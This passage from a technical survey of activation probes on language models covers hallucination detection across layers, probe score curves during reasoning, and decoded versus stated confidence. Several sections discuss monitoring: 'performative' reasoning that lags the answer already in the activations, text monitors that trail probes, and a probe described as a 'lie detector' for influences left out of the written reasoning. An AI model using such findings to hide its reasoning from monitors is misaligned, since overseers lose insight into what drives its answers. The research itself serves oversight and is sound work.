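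Only ACT-ViT's linear map is specific to one language model. The rest can therefore train on several models' answers at once, even if those models have different numbers of layers and activations of different lengths.

The remaining two designs come from Salehmohamed and colleagues, whose dataset holds activations from 32 layers and up to 96 tokens per answer. Their flattened transformer puts all 32 × 96 = 3,072 activations into one sequence and compares each with every other. Their two-step transformer first applies self-attention to the tokens within each layer and pools them into one summary per layer. A second transformer then compares the 32 summaries.

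| Design | What it compares | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | nothing | 0 |
| CLAP | 32 layers at one position | 1,024 |
| Two-step transformer | 96 tokens within each layer, then 32 layer summaries | 295,936 |
| Flattened transformer | all 3,072 activations | 9,437,184 |

The table leaves out the classification vectors, which add few pairs. ACT-ViT's 800 cells would make at most 640,000 pairs, and fewer when patches cover several cells. For L layers and T tokens, the flattened design has (LT)² pairs and the two-step design has LT² + L². When T is large, the flattened design has about L times as many pairs, which is 32 times as many here. At 1,000 tokens, it would have about 1 billion pairs, and the two-step design would have about 32 million.

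The two-step design saves this computation by not directly comparing different tokens at different layers. If the evidence lay in how token 12 at layer 8 relates to token 80 at layer 25, the probe could use it only if the summaries of those two layers kept the relevant information.

In practice, the difference in speed was small. Salehmohamed and colleagues measured 5.6 milliseconds per answer for the flattened transformer and 2.6 for the two-step one, when each processed many answers at once. The saving was much less than 32-fold, probably because both still have to process all 3,072 activations individually. The language model took 4.3 seconds to write each answer, so neither probe slowed the system noticeably.

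Storage matters more. Both transformers need the full 25 MB of activations per answer, while LayerMix needs five activations, or about 41 kB.

### How much CLAP gains

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which are factual, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. When the models always picked the most probable token, CLAP beat a linear probe on the last layer for all five models, by 0.1 to 2.5 points (1.3 on average).

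They also sampled eight or ten more responses per question, so the same question could have both right and wrong answers. With these responses in both the training and test data, CLAP beat the better of a linear and a nonlinear last-layer probe by an average of 1.0 point. It tied on one of the five models.

The last layer may be a poor one to probe, so these gains don't show that attention across layers helps. A second experiment on Llama-7B tested this more directly by replacing CLAP's transformer with a linear classifier on the shortened activations of all layers, joined end to end. Attention gave no advantage on familiar data. The linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for CLAP.

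Suresh and colleagues argue that attention helps on unfamiliar data. When they trained on TriviaQA or Natural Questions and tested on questions about which country a city is in, CLAP scored 0.574 and 0.558, and the version without attention scored 0.567 and 0.541. This is weak evidence because all four scores are close to chance and CLAP's scores varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.026.

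A broader test used 20 combinations of training and test sets. CLAP's AUROC was on average 1.4% higher than that of a probe on the layer with the best validation score, but on Llama-3.1-8B it was 1.6% lower. CLAP did better on three models and worse on two than a rule that used whichever layer's probe was most confident about each answer. On unfamiliar data, attention therefore has a small and inconsistent advantage over choosing a good layer.

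CLAP can still be useful in a larger system. Suresh and colleagues used it to check each answer and replaced the flagged ones with answers generated using DoLa, a method that contrasts the final layer's predictions with those of earlier layers. Across three models and two question sets, this raised the share of correct answers from 42.1% to 53.8%. Using DoLa for every question raised it to only 49.1%, because doing so also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

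### The grid as an image

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on three models and five datasets, for 15 combinations in total. Their main baseline was a logistic regression on the best single activation. For each combination, they used validation data to choose the layer, one of six token positions, and the regularization strength. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations.

| Probe | Training data | Mean AUROC |
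|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on one activation | one model and dataset | 0.825 |
| MLP on the reduced grid | one model and dataset | 0.792 |
| ACT-ViT | one model and dataset | 0.844 |
| ACT-ViT | all 15 combinations | 0.855 |

The MLP had access to far more of the grid than the logistic regression but scored 3.3 points lower. More input can therefore make a probe worse if the probe has no suitable way to process it. When trained on the same data as the logistic regression, ACT-ViT scored 1.9 points higher overall but lower in 4 of the 15 combinations. Training on all 15 combinations added another 1.1 points, and ACT-ViT then scored lower only on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

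A coarse grid keeps most of the benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, reducing the activations to 4 layers by 20 positions gave an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.88 for the standard size and 0.81 for the single activation. Training took about a minute.

Sharing data between models also reduces the number of labels a new model needs. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on two models, froze everything except the linear map, and trained a new map for the third. This beat the best earlier method in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. *UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that take images, using a probe that scores individual tokens.

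These results don't show whether ACT-ViT benefits from reading several layers or several positions, because each logistic regression used one token. An attention probe on a single layer would have helped separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

Sharma and colleagues compared ACT-ViT with their own method, LOTUS, splitting the data by question to avoid leakage. LOTUS summarizes each entry over the tokens by its maximum and its 5th and 95th percentiles. It compresses these summaries from nine layers into 896 numbers and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. LOTUS scored higher than ACT-ViT in six of eight comparisons, though one was nearly a tie. ACT-ViT scored 1.1 and 3.1 points higher in the other two, both on TriviaQA, which had by far the most training data.

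LOTUS ignores token order. When Sharma and colleagues divided each answer into consecutive sections and summarized them separately, the AUROC rose by at most 0.4 points. Using several layers also added little, at least in the one case where they report single-layer scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, on questions with a passage containing the answer, probes on the maximum at a single layer had an average AUROC of 0.868 across nine middle layers, compared with 0.879 for the complete method. The best of the nine scored at least as high as their average, so combining them added at most about one point.

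They also checked how well each method separates right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe that only recognizes hard questions can get a high ordinary AUROC, but it would score 0.5 within a single question. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ACT-ViT's AUROC fell from 0.854 to 0.785 when answers were compared within each question. ACT-ViT therefore keeps most of its performance, but some of it comes from the question rather than the answer.

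### The comparison on LLaMA-2-7B

In April 2026, Salehmohamed and colleagues compared five cross-layer designs on LLaMA-2-7B's answers about short passages, using the labels from their judge, Mistral-7B. They used 10,500 answers for training and validation and 5,000 for testing.

The simplest probe averages all activations over layers and positions and passes the result to an MLP. The layerwise probe averages only over positions, gives each layer's average to a small network, and adds up the outputs. Another probe uses attention to combine the layers at each token, then applies a transformer to the tokens. The remaining two probes are the flattened and two-step transformers.

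| Probe | Test AUROC | Cross-validation AUROC | AUROC on the training pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on the overall mean | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.953 |
| Layerwise networks | 0.807 | 0.800 | 0.866 |
| Attention over layers, then tokens | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.919 |
| Flattened transformer | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| Two-step transformer | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.895 |

The two-step transformer did best on the test set and the flattened one in cross-validation. Both differences are under one point, so neither design is clearly more accurate. The two-step design is the better choice because it needs less compute.

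Salehmohamed and colleagues interpret the transformers' advantage as a sign that the signal is distributed across layers. However, the MLP on the overall mean is a poor baseline for that claim. Its score fell from 0.953 on the training pool to 0.744 on the test set, which suggests severe overfitting, while the two-step transformer's score fell by less than 0.04. Much of the difference between them could therefore come from how well each probe was regularized.

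The overall mean also mixes useful layers with useless ones. Keeping the layers apart raised the test AUROC by 6.3 points, more than half of the total gain of 11.4. But a probe on the single best layer might have gained as much or more, and the comparison doesn't include one, either as a well-regularized linear probe or as an ordinary attention probe.

The study also covers only one fairly old model and one dataset, and the labels contain the judge's mistakes. Some questions have no answer in the passage, so the model should decline to answer them. A probe could raise its score by recognizing the wording of these refusals, which would be weak evidence of how the model represents a false claim.

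### LayerMix and the single direction

Lee and colleagues' LayerMix study, from August 2026, reached the opposite conclusion about complex probes. It tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on three datasets, for nine combinations. The models read existing texts, some correct and some hallucinated, instead of writing their own answers, and the probes used the activation at the last token.

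| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, last layer | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average over all layers' probes | 0.944 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.952 |
| LayerMix, five layers | 0.954 |

CLAP beat the last-layer probe by 1.0 point, about as much as in Suresh and colleagues' own tests. It did badly here only against probes on good layers, which Suresh and colleagues left out of their main comparison.

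The margin between CLAP and logistic regression is somewhat uncertain, partly because CLAP trained on two thirds of the data in each round while the other probes trained on four fifths. Regularization also affects the margin. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, stronger regularization alone raised the score of logistic regression on the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957, a gain almost as large as the gap between CLAP and the best layer.

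LayerMix gained only 0.2 points over the best single layer. It is more practical, though, because it selects layers using only training data, whereas the best-layer result requires knowing in advance which layer will do best. Averaging all layers did slightly worse than either, presumably because the average includes the poor layers.

Lee and colleagues also investigated why such simple probes work. They computed the average activation of the correct texts, μ₀, and of the hallucinated texts, μ₁, and took the difference:

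$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

They then scored each text by δ·x, the position of its activation along this one direction, and reached an AUROC of 0.834. Unregularized logistic regression on all entries reached 0.928, so the single direction achieved 78% of the regression's improvement over guessing (0.334 of 0.428). Adding four more directions raised the AUROC to 0.891. When the researchers removed δ from every activation, the AUROC fell to 0.499.

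The last result sounds stronger than it is. Removing δ makes the two classes' averages identical, so any linear score then has the same average for correct and hallucinated texts:

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta\cdot x}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w\cdot(\mu_1' - \mu_0') = 0 \ \text{ for every } w$$

A linear probe will therefore usually perform close to chance after this step, whatever else the activations contain. This near-chance result doesn't show that the other directions are useless.

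In fact, the other directions account for the rise from 0.834 to 0.952. The example with layers 12 and 20 shows how this can happen. There, the two classes differ on average only in the value at layer 12, so δ = (1, 0). Removing δ leaves just the question's difficulty, which says nothing about errors. But the best linear probe uses the weights (1, −1), because the second value cancels noise in the first. More generally, the best linear direction is often not δ itself but

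$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where the matrix Σ records how the entries vary together within each class. With about 4,000 entries, Σ is hard to estimate from a few thousand texts. A method that estimates it cautiously reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between δ alone and regularized logistic regression. So a large part of the remaining signal comes from cancelling noise, which a linear probe can do.

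Replacing logistic regression with an MLP on the same activations changed the AUROC by no more than 0.2 points in any of the nine combinations. This is more direct evidence for a linear signal. Lee and colleagues also changed activations along δ while a model ran, which tests whether the network uses this direction.

All these results apply to existing texts read at the last token. Such texts are good controlled examples, but the correct and hallucinated ones may also differ in style. Length gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, so it doesn't explain the results, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude other such differences.

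In a small test, δ computed from existing texts did not transfer to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and δ was almost at right angles to the direction computed from the generated answers. Even the directions from the three datasets of existing texts had little in common. Generated answers could still have a strong mean difference of their own, but a probe would have to learn it from generated answers.

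### Do the two studies conflict?

The measurements don't conflict. Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes used up to 96 activations per layer, taken from an answer as the model wrote it, while Lee and colleagues' probes used one activation per layer, taken from a text that the model had only read. The datasets and labels differ too, so comparing 0.858 for the two-step transformer with 0.952 for logistic regression doesn't show which probe is better.

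The interpretations do conflict. Salehmohamed and colleagues conclude that the signal is distributed across layers and needs a complex probe, while Lee and colleagues conclude that a good layer and strong regularization are nearly enough. The second conclusion is well supported for a single position in existing text. Neither study tested it on generated answers, apart from the small transfer test by Lee and colleagues. Salehmohamed and colleagues used generated answers but did not include the simple probe.

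The other results suggest that, for generated answers, using many positions matters more than using many layers. ACT-ViT beat the best single activation by 1.9 points on the same training data. In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, a summary of many positions at one layer came within about a point of their complete method. This evidence is indirect and comes from different models and datasets.

An experiment on one set of generated answers could decide the matter by varying layers and positions separately:

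| | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | logistic regression | LayerMix and CLAP |
| All tokens | mean probe and attention probe | two-step transformer |

The probes would need to be trained on the same answers, with all answers to a question on the same side of the split. Their layers, regularization and learning rates would need to be tuned with equal effort on validation data. Training each probe with several seeds would show how large a difference between probes could come from the choice of seed alone, and human labels for part of the test set would limit the effect of the judge's mistakes.

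If the attention probe on one layer matched the two-step transformer, the transformer's advantage in the LLaMA-2-7B study would come from its use of positions and from comparison with weak baselines. If the two-step transformer won clearly, generated answers would contain information that an attention probe can't read from a single layer. Training the same probes on existing texts, with the same model and questions, would show whether the transformer's advantage depends on the model writing the answer itself.

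## Following a state while the model generates text

Running a probe after every new token gives a score curve, which shows how the probe's estimate changes as the model writes. If the probe is trained to predict the model's final answer, each point on the curve is a forecast of that answer from the text so far.

### What the shape of a curve can mean

Suppose a probe's probability for option B rises from 0.3 to 0.9 around token 250 of a model's reasoning. This may be because the model has just computed something that favours B. But the probability could also rise because the model has written a sentence that rules out the other options, which anyone reading the text could notice, or because it is about to write the letter B while going through the options in order.

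How fast the curve can change depends on how the probe pools tokens. Suppose each of the first 300 tokens has a value of 1 (for B) and each later token has a value of −1 (against B). A last-token probe switches sides at token 301, while the mean of the values doesn't reach zero until token 600. If the later tokens have attention scores 3 higher than the earlier ones, each counts as much as e³ ≈ 20 earlier tokens, and an attention probe's weighted mean reaches zero about 15 tokens after the change. The curve can therefore reverse long after the model's state changes, and the state may have changed even if the curve never reverses.

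Chrabąszcz and colleagues saw these differences in seven reasoning models. Last-token scores moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so any single reading was unreliable. Mean-pooled curves were smooth but responded less and less as the text grew. The researchers preferred a running maximum. Their probe turns each activation into a set of features and keeps the largest value of each feature so far. These stored values never fall, but the score can, because some features count against the label. If a feature that indicates harm peaks early and then disappears, the score falls only if a feature that counts against harm reaches a new peak.

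A plateau in the probability can also be misleading. When a probe's output rises from 5 to 8, the sigmoid raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.9997, so the curve looks flat even though the evidence is still growing.

Averaging curves over many responses hides the timing of individual changes. If the probe's accuracy on each response jumps from 25% to 100% at a single moment, and these moments are spread evenly over the reasoning, the average rises in a straight line. A gradual rise in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model reaches each answer gradually.

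### Three readings of the coming answer

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways to predict the letter that a model will finally give, each using only the reasoning up to a certain point:

- Attention probe: the probe takes one layer's activations up to that point and returns a probability for each of the four letters.
- Forced answer: the researchers cut the reasoning off, add the marker that ends it and the opening of an answer, and record the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters as its next token.
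- Monitor: Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the question and the reasoning so far, and names the letter it expects the model to choose. It replies "N/A" if the text shows no clear preference.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68% on GPQA-Diamond. The best probe for GPT-OSS 120B was right 51% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions hardly changed the GPQA results. The linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance overall and did slightly better only towards the end of the reasoning.

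On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. The attention probes beat chance even at positions inside the question, before the model had written anything. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved at more similar rates.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model keeps writing as though it were still working out an answer that its activations already reveal. To measure this, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compare the slopes. Let P(u) be the probe's accuracy and M(u) the monitor's after a share u of the reasoning. The measure is

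$$\text{performativity} = \left|\,P'(u) - M'(u)\,\right| \quad \text{averaged over steps of 5\% in } u$$

If the probe stays at 85% while the monitor rises steadily from 15% to 85%, the value is 0.70. If both rise at the same rate, the value is 0. The researchers also computed the measure with the forced answer in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
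|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but smaller for GPT-OSS, whose value on GPQA-Diamond is still more than half its value on MMLU-Redux. The claim that hard questions bring out genuine reasoning therefore holds less clearly for GPT-OSS.

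Boppana and colleagues informally define performativity as the gap between the probe and the monitor, but the measure compares slopes, so it shows how fast that gap changes. If the monitor stayed 50 points behind the probe throughout, the value would be 0, even though the text would not reveal the answer at any point.

The monitor's instructions probably widen the gap at the start. The monitor must not solve the question itself and must reply "N/A" when in doubt, whereas the probe always has to pick a letter. DeepSeek-R1 answers most MMLU questions correctly, so a strong language model that was allowed to solve them could probably predict many of DeepSeek-R1's answers without reading the reasoning. The gap therefore shows how long the text goes without indicating a choice, but not that the activations contain information that nobody could infer from the question.

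The researchers repeated the comparison on four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, again averaged over positions, was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A larger model can presumably recall more answers directly, so it has less to work out in writing.

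### Backtracking and sudden shifts

Reasoning models often write phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider". If these phrases were only habit, they should be as common in responses where the probe is confident throughout as in other responses. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in the reasoning. They classed a response as highly confident if the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. DeepSeek-R1 gave 522 MMLU responses, and 215 of them met this criterion.

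Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps (paragraphs) in responses without large shifts in the probe's reading and 4.5% in responses with them. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. These rates show that turning points are about twice as common in responses with large shifts, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur almost exclusively there. Difficulty could also explain the link, since a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to go back over its work.

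If a turning point in the text reflects a shift inside the model, the two should also occur close together. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 points in the probability of the probe's top answer and checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often after such a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and for GPT-OSS the order partly reversed. The results also depended heavily on the cutoffs for shift size and number of steps, so they don't show whether the internal shift or the written one comes first.

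In individual cases, the probe's prediction can closely match the text. One question was about what a short piece of code prints in Python 3. The probe favoured option B from the start, which was the right answer for Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after the model had gone through all the options. When the model mentioned the difference between the two versions at step 38, both the text and the probe's prediction changed. On another question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave B more than 90% from the start, and its confidence didn't change even though the model went through the four options three times.

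### A leaning or a commitment

A probe that accurately predicts the model's answer early in its reasoning might be detecting a leaning that the rest of the reasoning could still overturn. Similarly, if a friend orders pasta nine times out of ten, you can usually predict their order before they have decided.

Forced answering helps because it needs no trained probe. If DeepSeek-R1 gives B when the researchers stop it after two steps, its own output layers can already produce B from what it has computed. But the interruption changes the task, because the model has to answer immediately and may guess something it would have revised. For the imitation models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these answers may depend too much on whatever the model is currently working on.

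The July 2026 study by Sarfati and colleagues looked more closely at the probabilities behind forced answers. It tested language models that the company Eternis had trained to forecast news events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The researchers made the 32-billion-weight model answer without reasoning. For 67% of questions in the main test set, this answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. On two sets of questions from other sources, the shares were 64% and 56%.

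When forced to answer, the models often spread probability over several plausible candidates. Reasoning made the leading candidate more probable for about two thirds of questions. It corrected only 4% of wrong forced answers and left 72% unchanged. These models therefore start with a strong leaning, but they end up giving a different answer for a third of the questions.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test. It counts a model as committed only from the point where its directly elicited answer is correct and stays correct at every later check. Suppose the answers elicited at six points are B, B, C, B, B and B, and B is correct. The model counts as committed only from the fourth point, even though the correct answer was already readable at the first. By this standard, the study's models usually committed only near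 the end of their reasoning. Because the test depends on later checks, a monitor can't apply it while the model is writing.

Han, Kim and Jeon replied more directly to Boppana and colleagues in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). Just before a model names an option, its activation has to contain the information needed to produce that name, so a probe might detect the next option to be mentioned instead of the final answer. To separate the two, they trained the same type of probe to predict each one from activations at the same tokens. They used synthetic puzzles with several named options, and chose tokens just before the model, Qwen3.5-4B, named a wrong option for the first time.

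At these tokens, the probe identified the candidate about to be named in 96.6% of cases, but the final answer in only 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Its accuracy on the final answer rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion to 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A peak in such a curve can therefore simply reflect the next word.

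These probes used a single activation, like the linear probes that had already failed for Boppana and colleagues. Han and colleagues got a very different result when they gave an attention probe all of the reasoning so far, using Qwen3-8B and MMLU questions. They tested it at positions where the next option mentioned wasn't the final answer. The probe predicted the final answer with accuracy 63 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common letter, and the next mention with accuracy 23 points higher. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe's advantage for the final answer was 40 points.

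That experiment also shows that the probe was following the model's answer rather than working out the correct option itself. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12% of the time.

Han and colleagues could not establish why the two experiments differ, because they changed the model, task, positions and probe all at once. They tried to vary the model and task separately, but several of the probes didn't train properly. Another result suggests that the probe's input matters. With only the last 64 tokens as input, their attention probe failed to find an early answer in the 7-billion-weight imitation of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it scored 29%, compared with 27% for always picking the most common letter. For the same model, Boppana and colleagues' probe, which used all the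 tokens so far, averaged 64% over the whole reasoning.

Han and colleagues conclude that both sets of measurements can be right, and that the mistake is treating an answer that a probe can read as a decision the model has made. This seems correct when probe scores are the only evidence. There is also other evidence for early decisions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing activations along a decoded direction can flip a model's choice to use a tool. That experiment tests whether the model uses the decoded information, which probe scores don't measure.

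### Stopping early

To save computation, whether more reasoning would change the model's answer matters more than whether the model has committed to one. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's probability for any answer letter reached a threshold, and took that letter as the answer.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions to which the probe gives an 80% probability turn out to be correct. The DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated on both sets of questions. The GPT-OSS probes were well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, which they hadn't been trained on.

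On MMLU-Redux, stopping at a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97%. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, presumably at other thresholds. If a model's original accuracy were 90%, keeping 97% of it would mean an accuracy of about 87%. The loss may come from probe errors or from questions where more reasoning would have helped.

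Each further check gives the score another chance to cross the threshold by accident, much as each extra token does for a probe that takes the maximum. Boppana and colleagues measured accuracy at the first crossing, so their figures already include these errors. A user with a noisier probe could require the score to stay above the threshold for several steps, though this would reduce the savings.

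Before the model began reasoning, Sarfati and colleagues forced it to give a single answer and measured how widely the probability was spread over the candidate answers. In the third of questions with the least spread, accuracy was 54% without reasoning and 56% with it. Reasoning raised accuracy from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the third with the most spread.

A small classifier trained on four such measurements decided which questions the model should answer immediately. This cut token use by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning. The test is less demanding than the exam questions, because skipping the reasoning on every question would have lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points on the main test set. The classifier uses the model's output probabilities, so it needs no probe on the activations.

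### Predicting behaviour from the whole curve

Chrabąszcz and colleagues wanted to know whether the shape of a curve contains information that its last point lacks. They used seven models with 4 to 32 billion weights, including a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The main task was again to predict harmful responses.

Their comparison of training data had already shown how much pooling matters. Averaged over the models and all four kinds of data, the AUROC was 0.720 for the last-token probe, 0.913 for the mean probe and 0.925 for the maximum probe. The last-token and mean probes are otherwise of the same type, so the large gap between them comes from pooling. The maximum probe is a much bigger network, with 46 to 86 million weights, so its small lead over the mean probe could come from its size.

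Three language models that read the written reasoning did worse than the probes, and the best of them averaged 0.822. However, the models saw only the reasoning, while the probes also had access to the prompt.

The researchers then computed several dozen features from each maximum-pooled curve and gave them to a random forest. The features fall into six groups:

- Overall level, such as the mean, the highest point and the last value.
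- Trend, such as the slope and the largest fall from a peak.
- Averages over each third of the curve, and the changes between them.
- The jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins.
- Persistence, such as the number of peaks and the longest stretch above 0.7.
- Landmarks, such as the position of the highest point.

They compared this classifier with the static probe, which uses only the last value of the same curve. Four training sets, four test sets and seven models gave 112 comparisons. The curve classifier did better in 89 of them and significantly worse in 14. In the 34 cases where the static probe scored below 0.70, the average gain was 21.7 points.

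The table shows the results on Aegis, a set of safety-related conversations. The probe itself trained on WildGuardMix in every case.

| Model | Static probe | Curve classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Curve classifier trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
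| Qwen3-32B | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

An AUROC of 0.307 is well below chance, so the probe ranks the cases largely in reverse. Flipping the sign of its score would raise the AUROC to 0.693, which would account for 38.6 points of the improvement for Gemma-4-12B. The classifier trained on Aegis could learn this flip from the labels. The classifier trained on WildGuardMix had less opportunity to learn it, because the same probe ranked the WildGuardMix test cases in the right order, with an AUROC of 0.862. That classifier still reached 0.802 on Aegis, so other features of the curve probably helped. For the five models without this reversal, the classifier trained on WildGuardMix gained 4.7 points on average.

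Better labels could also explain some of the gain. The static probe learned from existing texts placed in a template, while the curve classifier learned from how the models behaved. On the WildGuardMix test set, the curve classifier averaged 0.964 and the static probe 0.918, but a static probe trained on the models' own outputs averaged 0.960. For familiar data, the shape of the curve seems to add little once the static probe has equally good labels.

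Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that the gain was larger when the static probe was weaker. For arithmetic word problems, the correlation between the static probe's AUROC and the gain was −0.93. Part of this correlation comes from how the gain is calculated, as the curve classifier's AUROC minus the static probe's. If the curve classifier scored the same for every model, the correlation would be exactly −1.

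The most useful features for detecting harmful responses described where the curve ended up, while those for detecting errors in mathematics described how unsteady it was. The curve classifier beat the static probe by 6.3 points on average when the researchers held out one category of competition problems at a time, but it brought no gain for the five Qwen and Llama models in transfer between two mathematics datasets.

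How early a behaviour becomes predictable also depends on whether progress is measured as a share of the reasoning or in tokens. Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly at their best after 5% of the reasoning, while predictions of harm kept improving. Measured in tokens, predictions of harm levelled off first, at about 1,000 tokens, while those of mathematical errors were still improving at 4,000. The mathematical reasoning varied sixfold in length, so a fixed number of tokens covers very different shares of it. A live monitor can only use the token count, because the length of the response isn't known until it ends.

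A monitor of this kind would be most valuable when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses, the static probe caught 38.4% of the 508 such cases and the curve classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

### Stated and decoded confidence

Sarfati and colleagues asked whether a forecasting model's activations indicate more about its chances of being right than the probability it states. They used the Eternis model with 8 billion weights, which reads a question and several news articles, reasons, and then gives an answer and a probability. To predict whether the answer would turn out to be correct, they trained mean, attention and covariance probes at all 36 layers and at seven points from the start to the end of the reasoning.

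They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups forecasts of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts at 90% confidence, of which 70 come true, and 100 at 50%, of which 50 come true. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

The attention probes ranked answers well but were consistently overconfident. The researchers instead chose a covariance probe at layer 21, which ranked answers equally well and gave better-calibrated probabilities. This probe was no better than the model's stated probability at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 compared with 0.758), but its calibration error was about half as large (ECE 0.044 compared with 0.093). Answers that the model gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave with 75% confidence were right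 only 44% of the time. The probe's advantage may be slightly overstated, because the researchers appear to have chosen it by its results on the test questions.

Better calibration alone doesn't show that the activations contain extra information, because someone with a record of past forecasts could correct the stated probabilities, for example by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. Sarfati and colleagues tried such a correction in a separate experiment on mathematics. For a model trained to state its confidence, the corrected probabilities had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

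Two general-purpose models with no special training in forecasting provide stronger evidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated probability. The probe still did better when the researchers removed responses that mentioned a probability during the reasoning. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, a mean probe reached 0.768, compared with 0.669 for the stated probability, but after a similar check its lead was 5.5 points and no longer statistically significant. In GLM-4.5-Air at least, the activations contained information about correctness that the stated forecasts lacked.

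The researchers also tested whether probes detect influences missing from the written reasoning. They removed one news article at a time from the 8-billion-weight model's prompt. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, an attention probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

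Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which is generous because the model's output included its new probability and left out only the reason for the change. The probe's score doesn't supply that reason either. It estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, so it should usually move with the model's own estimate.

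## Checking whether the state is in the network or made by the probe

Suppose an exam question asks which number is prime: A) 21, B) 29, C) 33 or D) 39. An attention probe reads the model's activations and predicts that the model will answer B. The model may already have worked out the answer, or the probe may have learned, from training questions in which 29 was correct, to give the token "29" a high attention score. If the activation at that token also encodes the letter B, the probe can output B before the model has compared the options. The probe would then be picking the answer itself, using the model's link between each number and its letter.

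A probe on one activation has only the information that the model brought to that position, while a probe that reads every position has access to the whole text. More powerful probes can also compute more from what they read, and a language model used as a decoder could answer the exam question by itself.

### Control tasks

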